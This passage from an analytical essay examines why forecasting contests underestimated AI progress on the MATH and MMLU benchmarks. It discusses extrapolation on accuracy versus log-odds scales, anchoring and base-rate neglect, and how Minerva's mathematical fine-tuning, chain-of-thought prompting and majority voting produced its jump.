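The benchmark's creators extrapolated in a straight line on the accuracy scale to estimate that a score of 40% would require about 10³⁵ parameters. A fifteenfold increase in parameters, to 1.5 billion, had raised the score by 1.5 points to 6.9%, or 1.28 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33.1 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion times 10²⁶ is about 10³⁵.

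In log-odds, each tenfold increase in parameters adds 0.22, so the model needs about ten of them and reaches 40% at roughly 10¹⁹ parameters. That is sixteen orders of magnitude below the estimate on the accuracy scale, but still about 70 million times the size of GPT-3. Anyone who did the calculation properly would therefore still have agreed with Hendrycks and colleagues that size alone was hopeless.

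At realistic model sizes, a straight line in accuracy and one in log-odds give similar predictions. For a model with Minerva's 540 billion parameters, the accuracy line predicts 10.2% and the log-odds line 11.6%. Both are close to the crowd's 12.7% and about 40 points below Minerva's actual score. Noise in the data doesn't explain the gap. With 5,000 test problems, the 1.5-point difference between the smallest and largest GPT-2 has a sampling error of roughly one point either way. Even with the steepest slope within that error, the log-odds line predicts only 16% for a model of Minerva's size.

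It is unknown whether anyone in the contest did such a calculation. If they did, they chose the wrong trend. A line through four sizes of GPT-2 holds the training data and method fixed. The paper contained a sign that these mattered more than size, because the extra mathematical training made the smallest GPT-2 about as good as a version of GPT-3 with 130 times as many parameters.

There was also a reason to expect an unusually steep curve on MATH. The reader who recalled the early results pointed out that once a model can do elementary algebra reliably, many problems become solvable at about the same time. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one error spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 77% of the time solves 7% of such problems (0.77¹⁰), and one that gets each step right 93% of the time solves 48%. The log-odds of a correct step rise by only 1.4, but those of a correct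 answer rise by 2.5, nearly as much as Minerva's leap. The reader admitted to writing with hindsight, and the argument doesn't predict when the leap would come, but it justifies a much longer upper tail than the crowd's forecast had.

### The opposite mistake in 2022

After Minerva, MATH had records from two dates, and extending a straight line through them overpredicted progress. In July 2022, Steinhardt calculated that the record had risen 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that rate it would have reached 85.1% by June 2023, but the actual record was 69.6%. (His dates give 2.74 points a month, and about 83%.) Steinhardt treated the 85.1% as a ceiling and expected progress to slow.

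It would be natural to blame the accuracy scale here too, since the line ran into the flatter upper part of the curve. But log-odds at the same pace do worse:

| Method | Prediction for June 2023 | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pace since March 2021, in accuracy | 83% | +14 |
| Pace since March 2021, in log-odds | 88% | +18 |
| Crowd's 2021 pace, in accuracy | 59% | −11 |
| Crowd's 2021 pace, in log-odds | 65–66% | −3 to −5 |

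The two lower rows start from the new record of 50.3% and add the yearly gain that the crowd had forecast in 2021, before it knew about Minerva. That gain was 8.3 points for the year to June 2023, or between 0.60 and 0.67 in log-odds, depending on whether one uses that year's gain or the yearly average. Changing the assumed pace of progress moves a prediction by more than twenty points, compared with five to eight points for changing the scale.

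The best of the four is close to what the crowd did. Its revised median for June 2023 was 64.1%, which is 0.57 above Minerva's score in log-odds, against the 0.60 it had forecast for that year in 2021. Hypermind's participants appear to have moved their starting point and kept their pace. It may be a coincidence, but it was a good policy. Had they done the same for the later years, using their average pace of 0.67, the forecasts would have looked like this:

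| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Same pace, restarted from 50.3% | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 21% | 66% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 79% | 91.1% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

Most of the error in the later years was thus left over from the first leap. Not all of it, though. Between Minerva's result and the end of 2024, when Barnett's question on Metaculus closed at 94.8%, the log-odds rose by about 1.2 a year, well above the crowd's 0.67. (Near the ceiling such figures are fragile. Going from 94.8% to 96.4% adds 0.38, and a few faulty reference answers could make that much difference.)

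### MMLU and its uncertain starting point

For MMLU, even the shape of the crowd's forecast is in doubt, because several scores could count as the record in 2021. Besides GPT-3's 43.9% and UnifiedQA's 48.9%, the public leaderboard listed a version of GPT-3 with further training at 53.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained GPT-2 and two other small models partly on MMLU's practice questions. If GPT-3's further training also used those questions, the contest rules excluded the 53.9% score.

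The available evidence suggests that forecasters saw GPT-3's score of 43.9%. Planned Obsolescence describes their forecast as a rise from 44% to 57%. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), lists GPT-3's 43.9% in the same table as the crowd's forecasts of 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. But neither source reproduces the page contestants saw, and the best score that clearly qualified was UnifiedQA's 48.9%.

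| Starting score | Expected gain to June 2022 (points) | Expected gain, June 2022 to June 2023 (points) | Expected first gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.9% | 13.2 | 6.3 | 0.80 | 1.36 |
| 48.9% | 8.2 | 6.3 | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| 53.9% | 3.2 | 6.3 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

If accuracy started at 43.9%, the crowd expected a quick first year and then a marked slowdown, whereas if it started at 53.9%, the crowd expected progress to speed up. The forecast is close to a straight line only with a starting point of 48.9%. The expected gain was too small from any of these starting points, by a factor of 1.7 from 43.9% and about four from 53.9%.

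Past MMLU scores gave little guidance on the pace of progress, because a straight-line forecast depended heavily on which two points it used. Extending the five-point rise in the best score between July 2020 and August 2021 gives about 53% for June 2022. Plotting scores by the models' release dates instead, from GPT-2 in February 2019 (32.4%) to UnifiedQA in May 2020, gives 76%. In log-odds, the first forecast stays at 53% and the second rises to 88%. The actual score, 67.5%, fell between these forecasts.

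The strongest evidence for the straight-line explanation comes from model size. Hendrycks and colleagues had also tested a UnifiedQA with 60 million parameters, which scored 29.3%, while the one with 11 billion scored 48.9%. Suppose a forecaster had used these two scores to predict how a UnifiedQA as large as GPT-3 would do. A straight line in accuracy gives 59%, close to the crowd's 57.1%. A straight line in log-odds, corrected for guessing, gives 68.5%, about a point above the actual record. The choice of scale alone would then account for nearly all of the first MMLU error.

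I would be easy to make too much of this match.

Chinchilla, which set the record, was a different kind of model with 70 billion parameters. The slope also depends heavily on one score barely above chance. The GPT-3 models didn't follow a smooth line either. The three smaller sizes scored at chance and only the largest scored well above it, so forecasters who looked at those scores had already seen a single increase in size take a language model from guessing to real knowledge.

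The second MMLU error fits the explanation worst of all, because a straight line on the accuracy scale would have been far more accurate than the Hypermind crowd's forecast of 72.5% for June 2023. By July 2022 forecasters had a usable history, from GPT-3's 43.9% in July 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022. A straight line through these two points reaches 85.0% in June 2023, and a straight line in log-odds reaches 83.6%. Both are within three points of GPT-4's score of 86.4%. Even treating Chinchilla's score as if it dated from the end of June 2022 would have given about 80%.

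### Curves fitted to many benchmarks

Researchers have since developed better forecasting methods than drawing a straight line, though it is unclear whether these would have helped in 2021. Early work found that some benchmarks are much more predictable than others. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) ranked the tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, by how predictable their scores were, and compared how scores on the most and least predictable tasks changed with scale. Ho and colleagues credit Owen (2024) with the point most relevant to MATH, which is that a language model's score is especially hard to forecast before the steep part of the curve begins.

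Knowing how much computation a developer will use is not enough to predict a benchmark score either. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as its predecessor Gopher, but used a model a quarter of the size and about four times as much text. Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and Chinchilla scored 67.5%. A curve that relates scores to computation alone would have predicted no gain, but the actual gain was 0.33 in log-odds, more than the crowd expected for the whole year from June 2022 to June 2023.

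The newer approach is to pool many benchmarks, so that easy ones track progress among weak models and hard ones track it among strong models. Ho and colleagues report that their single capability number explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, also estimates one capability number per model, on a logit scale. It first fits a set of anchor benchmarks that have scores for many models, so that newer benchmarks with few scores cannot distort the scale that connects older models to recent ones.

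In August 2021 MATH had only seven scores, all very low. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because most of the data on them come from the flat part of the curve. Applied to MATH in 2021, the method might well have produced another forecast that was too low. A single capability number also describes Minerva poorly, because it can't show that Minerva led Chinchilla only in mathematics and science.

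More informative scoring may help more than a better curve. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, rates AI agents on a scale of ten points per logit. The ratings take into account how far each attempt beats or falls short of a human reference solution and which parts of the task it got right, so two agents that both fail can still receive different ratings. MATH gave no credit for a nearly correct solution, although Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that the models' wrong solutions were often coherent and relevant to the problem. They also ran a test that could have served as a finer measure, giving a GPT-2 model part of the reference solution and letting it finish. When given all but the final answer, the model was right only about 40% of the time. A forecaster could have tracked that number as models improved, well before the main score moved, but in 2021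 it existed for only one small model.

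## Staying too close to the current record

The current record is the obvious starting point for a forecaster who fits no curve. People who start from a number in front of them often adjust too little from it, an error psychologists call anchoring. If Hypermind's participants did this, their forecasts would have stayed near the displayed score whatever the trend.

Anchoring probably lowered the forecasts somewhat, most visibly on MMLU in 2022. But if it was only as strong as in psychologists' laboratory experiments, it would account for only about three of the 37.6 points by which forecasters underpredicted the MATH score. Two other mistakes lead to similar forecasts and probably mattered more on MATH. Forecasters may have ignored how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks, or assumed that problems that are hard for people would be hard for machines.

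### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. Before each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65, even though the number had no bearing on the answer. Paying participants for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

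A simple way to express its strength is to treat each estimate as a weighted average of the anchor and what people would otherwise have believed:

estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × belief.

The two groups' anchors differed by 55 points and their estimates by 20, so the weight on the anchor was w = 20/55 = 0.36, and the underlying belief was about 34%.

People can also produce the anchor themselves. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The group that saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while the group that saw the same numbers in descending order gave a median of 2,250. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, so those who saw the larger numbers first started from a higher anchor.

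Anchoring also makes intervals too narrow. To name a 90th percentile, people start from their best guess and again move too little. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, about 30% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 98% of them, and proper scoring rules did not fix this. The problem was smaller when people judged the odds on a stated value. One group gave 10th or 90th percentiles for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. Those percentiles imply odds of 9 to 1, but events that the group had given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median answers and put the odds at only 3 to 1.

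Eli Lifland's record on Metaculus shows the same contrast. In a review of his forecasting in 2022, he found that nearly all his very confident yes-or-no predictions had come true, but too many numerical outcomes had fallen in the extreme tails of his distributions. Hypermind also asked for numerical distributions, so anchoring could have kept the crowd's median too close to the current record and its upper tail too close to the median.

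People also tend to underestimate the chance of an event that can happen in several ways. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which people could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, putting each marble back. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%, yet most people preferred a bet with a 50% chance. They seem to have started from the 10% and not gone up far enough. A benchmark record can also be raised in several ways, since only one team has to succeed. If seven laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough on MATH, a breakthrough is more likely than not, but a forecaster who thinks about one laboratory at a time will find it improbable.

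### The MMLU forecast of August 2022

Hypermind's revised forecast for MMLU is the best evidence of anchoring on the existing record. The record was Chinchilla's 67.5%, and the crowd's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. That was lower than the 74.2% that a model with the strengths of both Chinchilla and Minerva would have scored.

The comparison is a little less damning than it looks. Minerva's lead depended on majority voting, which means sampling many answers and submitting the most common one. With a single answer per question it scored 63.9% on the scientific and mathematical subjects, and the combined figure drops to 70.5%. Nor had anyone built the combined model. Minerva belonged to Google and Chinchilla to DeepMind, and Steinhardt put the chance that someone would combine their strengths within the year at about 65%. If nothing else could have raised the record, the expected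 score was

0.65 × 74.2 + 0.35 × 67.5 = 71.9%.

That is almost exactly the crowd's median. Hypermind's participants were in effect forecasting this one improvement, with about the probability Steinhardt gave it, and almost no other progress for a year. They expected a smaller gain over that year than the previous gain, which had taken under four months. The record had risen from 60.0% to 67.5% between DeepMind's announcements of Gopher in December 2021 and Chinchilla in March 2022.

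Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour on both benchmarks and estimated the recent pace at about 1.2 points a month. They assumed it would slow to three-quarters of that, or 10.8 points a year, and Steinhardt settled on a median of 82%. If Hypermind's participants would also have predicted 82% without seeing the record of 67.5%, their answer of 72.5% implies that they gave the record a weight of (82 − 72.5)/(82 − 67.5) = 0.66. That is nearly twice the weight people gave the number in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

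One contestant suspected that Hypermind's plot of current scores had lowered uninformed forecasters' predictions. This person was better placed than most to judge, because they had entered both Hypermind's contest and the XPT, and had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's result. But they were still guessing about other people's thinking, and they considered the plot useful in general.

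The crowd may also have updated its forecasts to start from the new record while keeping its old estimate of how fast scores would rise. In 2021 it had expected MMLU to rise 6.3 points between June 2022 and June 2023. Adding 6.3 points to the new record gives 73.8%, close to the revised median. On MATH too, the crowd seems to have started again from Minerva's score and kept its old estimate of the pace.

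### How fast scores rose on earlier benchmarks

Ignoring base rates is a separate mistake that does not depend on an anchoring number. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read short sketches of individuals from a group of engineers and lawyers and estimated the probability that each was an engineer. Some participants were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Both sets of participants gave almost the same answers. Without a sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%. But when a sketch said only that Dick was 30, married, able and well liked, which has no bearing on his profession, they ignored the proportions and answered 50% in both cases.

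Forecasters had many details about MATH to consider, including its intimidating contest problems and its creators' pessimistic calculation about model size. They could also have looked at how fast scores had risen on comparable benchmarks after release. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, raised this in a comment on Steinhardt's first review, using the example of LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. The record on LAMBADA rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. The record on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in about sixteen months, so this supposedly exceptional increase had a close precedent.

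Lifland also gave the example of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks on which models passed the human score in about 18 months. He listed giving this base rate too little weight among his mistakes in forecasting both MATH and MMLU. A chart in the 2021 paper on Dynabench, a platform for building harder tests, shows progress on a range of benchmarks, each scaled from its starting performance to its ceiling. In July 2022, Steinhardt interpreted it as showing that huge gains often came immediately and smaller ones later. On another benchmark he looked at, scores rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then took another four months to pass 90%.

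These examples are a biased sample, because people went looking for them after Minerva or chose benchmarks that models had already solved. Lifland had not seen a thorough analysis. Progress on older benchmarks can stall. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the record was 90.94% in both June 2021 and February 2023, while the Metaculus crowd had expected it to reach 91.85%.

Evans gave a reason to expect new benchmarks to behave differently. Researchers had tried only a few models and methods on MATH, so the record was weak evidence of what was possible, and forecasters should have spread their probability widely. In a simplified case where attempts vary at random and do not improve on average, the next attempt beats the best of the previous n with probability 1/(n + 1). That probability is one in three after two attempts and about one in a hundred after a hundred. Evans thought that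 a score above 95% still deserved a very low probability, but that 80% should have had more than a 5% chance. He admitted that this was hindsight.

Giving even a little weight to the LAMBADA precedent would have helped. Suppose a forecaster in August 2021 had seen a 10% chance that MATH scores would rise as LAMBADA scores had, to somewhere around 49%, and otherwise agreed with the crowd. That forecaster would have given about a 5% chance to a score above 49%, so their 95th percentile would have been near 49%, and Minerva's score would have fallen at the edge of their 90% interval. Their median would barely have changed. To raise the median much, forecasters would have needed to believe that most new benchmarks behave like LAMBADA, and nobody had the data to show that.

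### Hard for people, hard for machines

A forecaster can know the base rate and still set it aside because they think a particular benchmark is exceptionally hard. In 2021, Lifland called MATH extremely challenging and doubted the crowd's forecast of 52% for 2025. He later thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn so many people to language models. Minerva's result also led him to move his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

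The Olympiad forecasts had no percentage score to anchor on, but Lifland's first date was still 22 years too late and his revised date eight years too late. A forecaster could therefore badly underestimate progress in mathematics even without a record to stay close to.

Matthew Barnett, who had posed the Metaculus question on MATH, made a public bet in 2022 against people who expected human-level AI soon. The terms listed several milestones, including performance on MATH and a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU. After Minerva, Barnett put his chance of winning at about 50% for the version ending in 2026 and 25% for the one ending in 2030. He wrote that his mistake was being too careless. He had not downloaded MATH and read through the problems until after Minerva, and had relied on its creators' description and on examples that bloggers had picked out. He found that many problems only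 required putting numbers into a formula, and that Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator, could do some of them. He also noticed that the 6.9% record came from a version of GPT-2, and that nobody had given a larger model the same extra training.

Barnett concluded that MATH had turned out to be easy, and that language models had not turned out to be especially good at mathematics. Someone on the other side of the bet replied that if existing models had this much unused ability, small changes in method could release it, which was a reason to expect faster progress. The later scores favour this reply, since Gemini solved 91% of MATH in 2024, which is far more than the easy problems. But Barnett was right that the record reflected how little anyone had tried, so it was a poor starting point even for someone who adjusted it generously.

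If forecasters judge difficulty by human standards, they should overestimate progress on tasks that people find easy. The contest's two vision benchmarks allow only a weak test of this explanation. People can easily classify the altered photographs in adversarial CIFAR-10, and the forecast was 3.8 points too high, as this explanation predicts and anchoring does not. People can also easily name what someone is doing in the short videos of Something Something v2, but that forecast was 2.3 points too low.

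### When the record is a good forecast

The current record is evidence about the next one, so staying close to it is often sensible. On the XPT's 38 resolved questions, which covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy as well as AI, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute still found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The forecasting journal Foresight reports that few participants in VN1, a 2024 forecasting competition, did better than a no-change model.

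The XPT result is weak evidence about young benchmarks, however. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. It would have done badly on language benchmarks. The table compares the change forecasters predicted from the current record with the change that followed. The last five rows come from the survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 that Epoch AI analysed. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 matches a human expert. OSWorld consists of simple tasks on a computer.

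| Benchmark and date | Record at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the rise foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 13% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 48.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 44% |
| MATH, June 2023 (revised) | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 72% |
| MMLU, June 2023 (revised) | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 26% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
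| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |

(Lifland gave the MMLU record in 2021 as 49.8%, presumably UnifiedQA's 48.9% with two digits swapped, so at least one contestant did not start from GPT-3's 43.9%. For the last two rows, the record rose to 24% and 71.7% while the survey was open.)

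All nine forecasts were more accurate than a rule that predicts no change. The survey also told its respondents the current scores, yet they predicted more than half of the rise on most benchmarks. They were unusually optimistic about AI, but their answers show that people can see the current record and still forecast well above it.

The Metaculus tournament shows why it is tempting to forecast close to the current record. Two of its questions closed about four months before their June 2021 deadline, when the crowd expected almost no change in either record. On WikiSQL, the database test, the record stayed at 87.8% and the forecast earned one of the best scores in the tournament, 5.94 on a scale where a flat distribution scores zero. On COCO, the test of finding objects in photographs, a new paper raised the record to 58.7, above the median forecast of 57.4, and the forecast scored −2.61.

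In notes on the tournament's worst misses, Prieto suspected that forecasters had anchored on the current record for PASCAL-Context, an image-labelling benchmark. Their forecasts drifted towards that record as months passed without a new result, although the next improvement was in line with the trend over several years. On an index of image-classification scores, the crowd's first forecast was nearly right, but it fell while no new results appeared. Across all 32 benchmark questions, eight outcomes landed in the top tenth of the forecast distribution, compared with about three expected for a calibrated crowd. But in the analysis for Open Philanthropy (2023), Prieto saw no obvious common cause behind the tournament's biggest surprises.

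### Telling anchoring from caution

Underestimates alone don't show whether forecasters anchored on the current record or reasonably expected slow progress, because a record never gets worse. A forecaster who correctly sees a 60% chance of no change will give the current record as the median, so any error will be an underestimate.

A decisive test of anchoring would show forecasters different numbers but the same evidence. Organisers could give everyone a benchmark's full history, ask half of them whether the next record will be above 10% and the other half whether it will be above 60%, and then ask everyone for a forecast. If forecasters had a considered expectation of slow progress, both groups would give similar forecasts. Anchoring would make the forecasts differ, with medians about 18 points apart if the effect were as strong as in the wheel of fortune experiment.

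The survey about 2025 came close to such a test by accident. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 during that time (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The record on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had already exceeded the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it.

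So the forecasts rose by about 40 points when the record rose by 22. Anchoring alone would have moved them by less than the record, about 8 points at the strength of the wheel. Respondents evidently treated o3 as news about the speed of progress as well as a new starting point, and slightly overdid it. (The people who answered before and after were presumably not the same, so some of the difference may reflect who they were.)

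The laboratory figure also gives a rough idea of how much anchoring could have mattered in the Hypermind contest. If participants gave the record a weight of 0.36, their median of 12.7% for MATH implies an underlying belief of

(12.7 − 0.36 × 6.9)/0.64 = 16%.

The same correction raises the first MMLU forecast from 57.1% to about 62%, and the revised one from 72.5% to about 75%. This accounts for almost half of the first MMLU error but only about a fifth of the second. For it to explain the whole error on MATH, participants would have had to privately expect a score of 50% and then give the record a weight of 0.87. Nothing Lifland, Steinhardt or Barnett wrote at the time suggests that anyone expected a score that high.

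## Techniques the forecasters did not foresee

Nobody who wrote about MATH in 2021 seems to have expected a score near 50% the next year, perhaps because nobody yet knew how to get one. Google's Minerva reached that score by combining three techniques. Google trained it further on mathematical text (domain fine-tuning), it wrote out its working before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), and its final answer to each problem was the most common of 64 attempts (majority voting).

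These techniques account for nearly all of the rise on MATH, but probably for much less of the rise on MMLU. A forecaster could not have worked out the size of their effect from research published by August 2021. This is a fair excuse for the crowd's low median, but a weaker one for treating any score above 20% as extremely unlikely.

### How each technique works

In one MATH problem, a line is parallel to y = 4x + 6 and passes through (5, 10), and the task is to find where it crosses the y-axis. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Minerva, includes the model's solution. Minerva wrote that parallel lines have the same slope, in this case 4, gave the line's equation as y − 10 = 4(x − 5), simplified this to y = 4x − 10, and set x to 0 to get −10.

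A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If it has to answer −10 straight away, it must do all the algebra in that one step. If it writes out its working, each line takes one small operation and can build on the lines before it. To get a model to do this, the user puts a few problems with full solutions in the prompt before the new one.

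Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested why chain-of-thought prompting helps. In one experiment, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no written steps to build on. In another, it answered first and explained afterwards. Both versions scored about as low as an immediate answer, so the benefit comes from what the steps contain. The prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

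Domain fine-tuning makes each step more reliable. Google's researchers continued training PaLM, the company's general language model, on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and research papers. They took care to keep the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often lost, so the model trained on many examples of equations like y − 10 = 4(x − 5) in use.

Majority voting deals with the errors that remain. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the line problem. Four give the correct answer, −10, two give 30 (a sign error), two give 6 (the other line's intercept), and two give other numbers. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but the vote selects −10 because it is the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They argued that correct lines of reasoning tend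 to reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do.

For voting to work, the right answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. In 64 attempts it would produce the right answer about 19 times, and if its errors were spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each would get about six votes. Voting backfires when one wrong answer is very common. If 40% of the attempts made the same error, the vote would usually be wrong, and adding attempts would make a wrong result more likely. Extra attempts soon stop helping. On MATH, Minerva's first 64 attempts gave it 97% of the accuracy it could reach by voting.

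### Where Minerva's 50.3% came from

Lewkowycz and colleagues trained Minerva in three sizes and tested the original PaLM models for comparison. Their scores on MATH allow a fairly clean breakdown:

| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

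Of the record's 43.4-point rise, moving from the old GPT-2 record to the largest PaLM gave 1.9 points, training on mathematical text gave 24.8, and voting gave 16.7. In log-odds, the training accounts for a little under two-thirds of the rise and voting for about a quarter. (The order matters somewhat. The paper gives no MATH score for PaLM with voting but without the extra training, so voting might have added more or less on its own.)

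Model size mattered less. Increasing it from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 6.0 points with one answer and 6.9 with voting. This probably understates the effect of size, because the largest model trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new collection, compared with 109 billion for the 62-billion-parameter model, and its voting used 64 attempts instead of 256.

The crowd's forecast of 12.7% was too low even for a small model trained on the right text. The smallest Minerva had about a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020, and its extra training took 14 days. It scored 14.1% with a single answer and exactly twice the forecast with voting.

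Chain-of-thought prompting alone helped very little. The largest PaLM model scored only 8.8% with the same four worked solutions in its prompt as Minerva. If chain-of-thought prompting had been the year's only new technique, the crowd's forecast would have been too high.

Chain-of-thought prompting had a very large effect on easier problems, such as those in GSM8K, a benchmark of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Steinhardt put PaLM's gain from the prompting at about 40 points, which brought its score to 56.5%. Extra mathematical training then added only 2.3 points, and voting added another 19.7. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), a study of how language models handle mechanics problems, attributes Minerva's gains largely to chain-of-thought prompting and voting. That fits the GSM8K results, but on MATH the training contributed more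 than either.

The techniques depend on each other, though. Minerva's voting used attempts with written working, and the extra training might have been worth much less to a model that had to answer immediately. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, reports that a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the benchmark's solutions solved 20.6% of the problems with written working and 5.2% without. Small models can evidently benefit from writing out steps after training on worked solutions, even though prompting alone doesn't help them.

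OpenAI could also have beaten the forecast. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave the same prompt to davinci-002, OpenAI's latest public model at the time, and it scored 19.1% with one answer per problem. Voting had raised Minerva's log-odds by about 0.7 at all three sizes, and the same gain would have raised davinci-002's score to about 32%. An outsider who paid for access could have tried this in the spring of 2022, but apparently nobody published such a result.

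Lewkowycz and colleagues found no clear sign that Minerva had memorized the test problems, although Google collected its web pages in January 2022, ten months after MATH appeared. They searched those pages for text matching the 100 problems on which the middle-sized model's attempts agreed most, read the 250 closest documents, and found none of the problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, and accuracy did not clearly drop. About 8% of the middle-sized model's correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. These answers counted as correct in the contest, but they are too few to change the size of the surprise much.

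### What forecasters could have known in August 2021

The idea of having a model write out its working was not new. The contest's rules let a model use scratch space before answering, so the organisers had thought of it. Wei and colleagues credit a 2017 paper with training models to write intermediate steps in ordinary language. In February 2021, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* argued that rewriting a prompt could significantly change a model's performance.

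On MATH itself, however, the published evidence was discouraging. When Hendrycks and colleagues had their best GPT-2 model write a full solution before its answer, accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake in a solution led to more mistakes later. They also added about three gigabytes of text from a mathematics question-and-answer website to a smaller model's training data. That model scored 6.0%, compared with 6.2% without the extra text, a difference well within chance.

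A careful forecaster who read the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues would have concluded that two of Minerva's three techniques didn't work. That was correct for GPT-2, but it was a mistake to assume the same of models a hundred times larger. The paper also warned against that assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues expected written solutions to become useful once models' own steps stopped leading them to wrong answers.

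They also explained why nobody had tested the combination that mattered most, a large model with extensive training on mathematics. Training on their collection of mathematics exercises had helped GPT-2 a great deal, but OpenAI's interface didn't allow outsiders to train GPT-3 on so much text. A forecaster could have noticed this and asked what would happen when a company with its own large model did the same training.

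The papers that would have made the techniques obvious all came out after the contest closed at the end of September 2021. In October, Cobbe and colleagues published the GSM8K results. They trained a second model, a verifier, to judge solutions, then generated 100 attempts at each problem and submitted the one the verifier ranked highest. They also tried a vote among the top-ranked attempts. Late that year, in *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" while adding long numbers or working out what a computer program would do. Wei and colleagues followed in January 2022 with chain-of-thought prompting, and Wang and colleagues in March with majority voting. Google announced Minerva at the end of June.

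Nye and colleagues called it surprising that existing models could do multi-step calculations when asked to show the steps. Five of them later helped write the Minerva paper. If one of Minerva's techniques surprised some of the people who built it, it is unreasonable to expect a part-time forecaster to have predicted that technique.

Even a forecaster who took the known value of mathematical training seriously would have ended up too low. Suppose someone had assumed that Hendrycks and colleagues' exercises would help GPT-3 as much as they had helped the smallest GPT-2, by the equivalent of 130 times as many parameters, and had used the GPT-2 trend of 0.22 in log-odds for each tenfold increase. GPT-3's score of 5.2% would have risen to

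σ(−2.90 + 0.22 × log₁₀ 130) = σ(−2.44) = 8%.

That is below the crowd's forecast. Nothing in the results available in 2021 indicated that training a large model on mathematics would raise its score by 25 points.

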